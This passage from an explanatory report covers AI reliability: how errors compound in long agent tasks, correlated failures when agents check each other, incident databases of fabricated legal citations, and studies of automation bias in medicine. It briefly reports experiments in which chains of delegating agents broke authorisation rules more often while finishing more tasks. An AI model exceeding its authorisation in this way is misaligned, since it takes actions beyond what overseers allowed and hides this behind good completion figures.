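The failures have changed too. In the 2025 round, Scale AI found incomplete or malformed work in 35.7% of failed submissions, including truncated videos and empty folders that any client would spot. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining gaps in the best models are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. Astra's misread experiment fits that description and is harder to catch than an empty folder.

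### How errors compound

A job with many requirements is hard to get entirely right. If a model meets each of ten requirements 90% of the time, independently, it meets all ten only 35% of the time. This helps explain why Claude Fable 5 satisfied every criterion on only 3% of tasks in AA-Briefcase, a test of office work with thousands of messy input files, even though it had the highest pass rate on individual criteria (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

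The same thing happens over time when an agent works through a long task. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. If T is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, then its chance of success on a task of length t is

success = 0.5^(t/T)

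Suppose T is 10 hours, meaning an agent completes 10-hour tasks half the time. On this model, it would have an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 3.2 hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 9 minutes or less.

METR, which evaluates AI models, has data that can test this. It measures task length by how long a skilled person needs, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. In November 2025 its figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Ord's model would predict about 93 minutes at 80%, more than three times METR's figure. Claude Opus 4.5 is now old and the estimate was rough (METR's range for the 50% figure ran from under 2 hours to over 20), but a slight error in the constant-rate model is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

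A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Some short tasks need a skill the AI model lacks, so it fails them. These failures lower the success rate on short tasks, while the long tasks it finishes tend to be ones that suit it. The average risk per minute therefore falls as tasks get longer, instead of staying constant as in Ord's model. As a result, a business gains less reliability from shortening a task than Ord's formula predicts.

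Error recovery makes agents more reliable on long tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps, and every mistake is fatal, it succeeds 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it succeeds about 90% of the time. So a modest improvement in self-checking can greatly increase the length of task an agent can finish, even if it makes mistakes just as often. But an agent can only recover from a mistake while the action is reversible, and it may not be able to get back a payment it has sent.

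Errors can also be correlated. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so an engineer can't simply multiply their individual reliabilities. The effect depends on the design. Companies rely for safety on designs in which one agent checks another's work. If each agent fails 10% of the time, independence would leave 1% of errors uncaught, but agents that fail on the same cases would leave the full 10%. If the two agents instead do successive halves of a job, shared failures help, since both would succeed 90% of the time rather than 81%.

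Pan and colleagues also describe experiments with chains of agents that delegate work to one another. In some of them, longer chains finished more tasks but broke authorisation rules more often, a problem that completion rates can hide.

### Counting failures after release

Tests before release miss a lot that records of actual harm should capture. The best-known record is of fake legal precedents, which the 2025 report mentions. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material, mostly fake citations. It passed 500 cases in autumn 2025, when he was finding several new ones a day.

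Nobody knows how many court filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI, so the 500 cases can't be converted into a failure rate. They would mean a recorded fabrication in 0.05% of these filings if there were a million, or 1% if there were 50,000. Growth in the number of cases is just as hard to interpret. If cases double while the use of AI triples, the rate per filing falls by a third. Some of the growth may also come from better detection, because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for fake citations.

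Courts are about the best place to look for fabrications, because a citation either exists or it doesn't and the other side has a motive to check. The database still omits any fabrication that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about it. People who follow bad chatbot advice at home usually leave no record.

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor is much broader. It uses software to gather news reports from around the world and sort them into incidents, where an AI system contributed to actual harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. It therefore mostly measures press coverage. Failures that are strange or dramatic, or that involve a famous company, get into the news, while a thousand small billing errors probably won't. Countries with more journalists, or more journalists who write about AI, will seem to have more incidents.

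Which errors get recorded also depends partly on luck. The Air Canada error is on record only because one customer persisted over a few hundred dollars. Other customers may have received the same false answer and paid the full fare.

The counts are also a poor measure of severity. A database can list a judge's mild warning and a client's lost case as one entry each. Pan and colleagues mention a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained non-existent references and a made-up quotation from a court. Whether those errors were an embarrassment or a serious harm depends on whether anyone made a decision because of them, which a count of incidents doesn't show.

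Incident reports are still useful for learning how systems fail, which is how Raji and colleagues used theirs. Pan and colleagues likewise recommend using such reports to classify the causes of failures, but not to calculate failure rates. For rates, they want public registries that record how widely a system is deployed and how much it does, measured in hours of work or tool calls. Self-driving cars are a model, because analysts can divide failures by miles driven. AI companies already log much of the equivalent information for billing, so disclosure is a bigger obstacle than measurement.

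Even then, a rate would apply only to the system that produced it. Pan and colleagues argue that a company that changes the model, the prompt or the tools must retest the affected parts, because the old evidence may no longer hold. A useful registry would therefore have to record versions as well as failures.

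## Why users accept wrong answers

Two rates describe how well users tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The overreliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that users accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of its right answers that they reject.

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. The user accepts 86 of the 90 right answers and 9 of the 10 wrong ones. Overreliance is 9/10, or 90%, and underreliance is 4/90, or about 4%. The user rejects only five answers, four of which are right. About 91% of the answers the user accepts are right, but this is little evidence of good judgement, because accepting everything would have given 90%.

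A high overreliance rate doesn't prove that the AI misled anyone, because people might have made the same mistake alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), an AI assistant followed consultations, but doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not. Only the 17-point difference could be due to the AI's influence, and it was not statistically significant. A better measure records users' own answers before they see the AI's, then counts how often they switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, or from a wrong answer to the AI's right one.

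### Automation bias

Psychologists studied automation bias in aviation long before chatbots existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that people in that research overlooked problems an automated system failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of work in aviation, medicine and the military traced such failures to how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Someone with several things to watch gives less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a similar conclusion by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information.

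Rare errors are harder to catch partly because reviewers who seldom find one have less incentive to keep checking. Each check takes the same effort, however often the AI is wrong. If it is wrong once in 10 answers, a careful reviewer finds an error about every 10 checks. If it is wrong once in 200, the reviewer does about 199 fruitless checks for each error, and each of those makes checking seem like a waste of time.

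A more reliable AI can leave fewer errors overall even if users rely on it too much. If its error rate falls from 10% to 1% while overreliance (the share of wrong answers that users accept) rises from 50% to 90%, the number of accepted errors falls from 5 per 100 answers to 0.9. Overreliance becomes a problem when a company drops other safeguards because a human is supposedly checking the answers.

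Experts also accept wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

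*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias but four that did not (though its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten). Many of the findings of automation bias came from online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real jobs.

### Experiments with wrong advice

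The main example of automation bias in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is an experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 people to check ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The figures were presented as AI output, but the researchers had planted the errors by hand, basing them on mistakes that language models had made. Some participants only had to mark the wrong figures, while others also had to correct them.

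People who had to supply a correction for any figure they rejected accepted more wrong figures. The 2026 edition reports this but omits that their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% against 66% for the others. The extra work also discouraged them from rejecting correct figures, so underreliance fell while overreliance rose.

Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than people who liked it. But four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, and scepticism helps when most suggestions are wrong. With an AI that is right nine times out of ten, the same attitude could make people less accurate by leading them to reject correct suggestions.

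Some of the errors were also hard to see. Participants caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, perhaps because extra effort doesn't help someone who has misunderstood the rules.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people choose to answer at all when AI advice is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could also see advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got nearly all of these questions wrong. In some groups, people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. The table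 shows the share of questions people declined.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice appeared automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. The AI's advice must therefore have replaced some right answers, as well as supplying answers where people had none. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people's average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

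Because the errors were engineered, the experiment provides limited evidence about everyday use. Nearly every answer that relies on an adviser who is almost always wrong will be a mistake, but answering instead of saying "I don't know" is usually the correct decision when the adviser is right 90% of the time. Under the experiment's payments, answering makes sense for anyone who thinks the AI is more than 50% likely to be right, as someone used to good chatbots easily could. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, although all three missed the hardest one.

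The fall in accuracy is therefore not an estimate of how chatbots affect people's accuracy. The fall in "I don't know" answers is better evidence that people treat an available answer as good enough, but Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the advice is usually right. In the second experiment, money made people more careful. They asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and got 17% right instead of 10%.

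### Patients and doctors

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised Oxford study with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios, named conditions that might explain them and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search.

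Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group was significantly better than these users at naming conditions and about equal at choosing the level of care.

Overreliance explains only part of this. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's opening message left out information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, so many users must have ignored a correct suggestion. But only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and users were not much better at picking out the correct ones. The advice was also sometimes unreliable.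 Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six frontier models chose an acceptable level of care in 81.8% of written cases. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a worse result for a consumer product, ChatGPT Health, which underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies in one test. No human users took part in either test, and in the Oxford study neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well real people would do.

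Doctors sometimes rely on AI too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested GPT-4 with 50 physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists who did not improve on average with AI assistance because they gave the AI's output too little weight.

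The clearest randomised evidence that doctors over-rely on AI comes from Pakistan. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases. All could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, but for half of the physicians, researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI. Those given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, it would average about 28 points on those cases.

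An error rate of one in two is far higher than doctors would see in practice. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with a flawed assistant do worse than doctors with no assistant.

Several trials published in 2026 found a net benefit from AI assistance. Cusacovich and colleagues tested an assistant built on GPT-4o with 13 family doctors in 260 simulated consultations. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The comparison favoured the AI because doctors without it could not look anything up. The company that makes the assistant is also one of the study's listed affiliations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another randomised trial in which doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, whether the AI gave a first or a second opinion. That trial appeared earlier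 as the preprint *From Tool to Teammate* by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025).

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 dermatology physicians who answered questions alone and then saw answers with citations from a system built on Llama 4 Scout. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They switched answers 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their answers 64.6% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

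Specialised systems can do much better than that. In a randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists using AI corrected 477 of 5,264 readings and made 32 worse. That system does one narrow job, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which doctors' notes looked much the same with and without the chatbot's help. This is some evidence that doctors were not copying its assessments wholesale, but the notes could still contain a few serious mistakes.

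Long use of AI might also weaken the skills people need to catch errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' unaided tumour detection fell by about 6% after some months of AI-assisted work. The study, from Poland, measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a precancerous growth. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, that share fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, so the 2026 edition understates the effect.

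The cause is less certain than the size. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned that factors other than AI might have influenced the result. A later Norwegian trial, reported in Pedersen, Mori and colleagues' *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a detection system. Experienced doctors found larger polyps in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after, while inexperienced doctors found them in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant. For experienced doctors, the results are still consistent with a fall to about 23%, so some loss of skill remains possible. Both studies concern specialised image-recognition tools,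 and neither shows how years of consulting a chatbot would affect a doctor's reasoning.

### Ways to correct users' trust

An AI could reduce this problem by sounding unsure when it is likely to be wrong, but current models' wording is a poor guide to whether their answers are right. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models used hedges such as "I think" or "might" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A user who rejected every hedged answer and accepted the rest would accept about 75% of the wrong answers (overreliance) and reject about 11% of the right ones (underreliance).

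The study probably makes models look more confident than they have to be. The models were told to answer concisely, which may discourage hedging, and those with adjustable reasoning ran at the lowest setting. The study also included none of the leading closed models.

Hedging can help. In a 2024 experiment with 404 people, Kim and colleagues found that phrases like "I'm not sure, but" made users agree with an AI less often and answer medical questions more accurately, though they still accepted some wrong answers. But in the radiology research that *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes, uncertain AI recommendations worsened doctors' performance. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led that work, suggests showing AI assistance only when the doctor is unsure, and having doctors handle cases alone when the AI is unsure.

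Citations have larger effects, both good and bad. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, the AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians who rated its citations thought at least one supported the answer, and on 65.8% of the rest. Trusting a supported answer was therefore sensible on average. Physicians who were wrong switched to the AI's right answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. But when the AI was wrong and physicians had been right, the share who kept their answer fell from 92% to 34.8% if they thought a citation supported the AI's answer.

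That last comparison is based on 25 and 23 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy even when they came with visual explanations.

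A more basic weakness of a standard disclaimer is that it appears on right and wrong answers alike. Take the user who accepts 86 of 90 right answers and 9 of 10 wrong ones, and suppose a warning makes them reject one in nine of those accepted answers. They avoid one error but also reject about ten right answers. This could still be worthwhile if an error would be very harmful, as with a drug dose, but not for most questions.

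In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people stop and think, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but users liked the most effective ones least, so a company that competes for users has little reason to adopt them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that people often delegate work to AI because it is convenient.

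The 2025 report recommends AI literacy training, but the evidence for it is thin. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it couldn't measure how much the training helped. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do before they used a chatbot for diagnosis. With the chatbot, 65 improved and 26 got worse. Training may help more if it also teaches the subject, since people in the emissions experiment mostly missed errors they lacked the knowledge to recognise.

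The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also proposes "reliance drills", in which an organisation occasionally tests whether its staff rely on AI too much, for instance by planting errors in the AI's output. Airport security does something similar when it projects images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. Planted errors make mistakes less rare, so they should help keep reviewers alert, and they let an employer measure overreliance directly. The 2026 edition gives no measured effect for the drills. A drill should also include right answers, because staff who reject everything would pass a test made only of errors. The organisation also has to make sure the planted errors never reach a customer.

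### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act addresses overreliance mainly in high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or triage emergency patients. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use that cover a system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that its overseers can stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. Organisations that use the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

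An ordinary chatbot usually falls outside these rules. Developers of general-purpose models must tell companies that build on these models about the models' capabilities and limitations, but this information need not reach the chatbot's users.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). For uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

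Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025. In its original form, it requires AI providers and organisations that use AI to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff understand AI well enough. It covers employees and others who operate AI on a company's behalf, so it would not have helped an airline customer like Jake Moffatt. The European Commission's Omnibus proposal would have replaced this duty with one on the Commission and national governments to encourage AI literacy, so companies should check the amended article.
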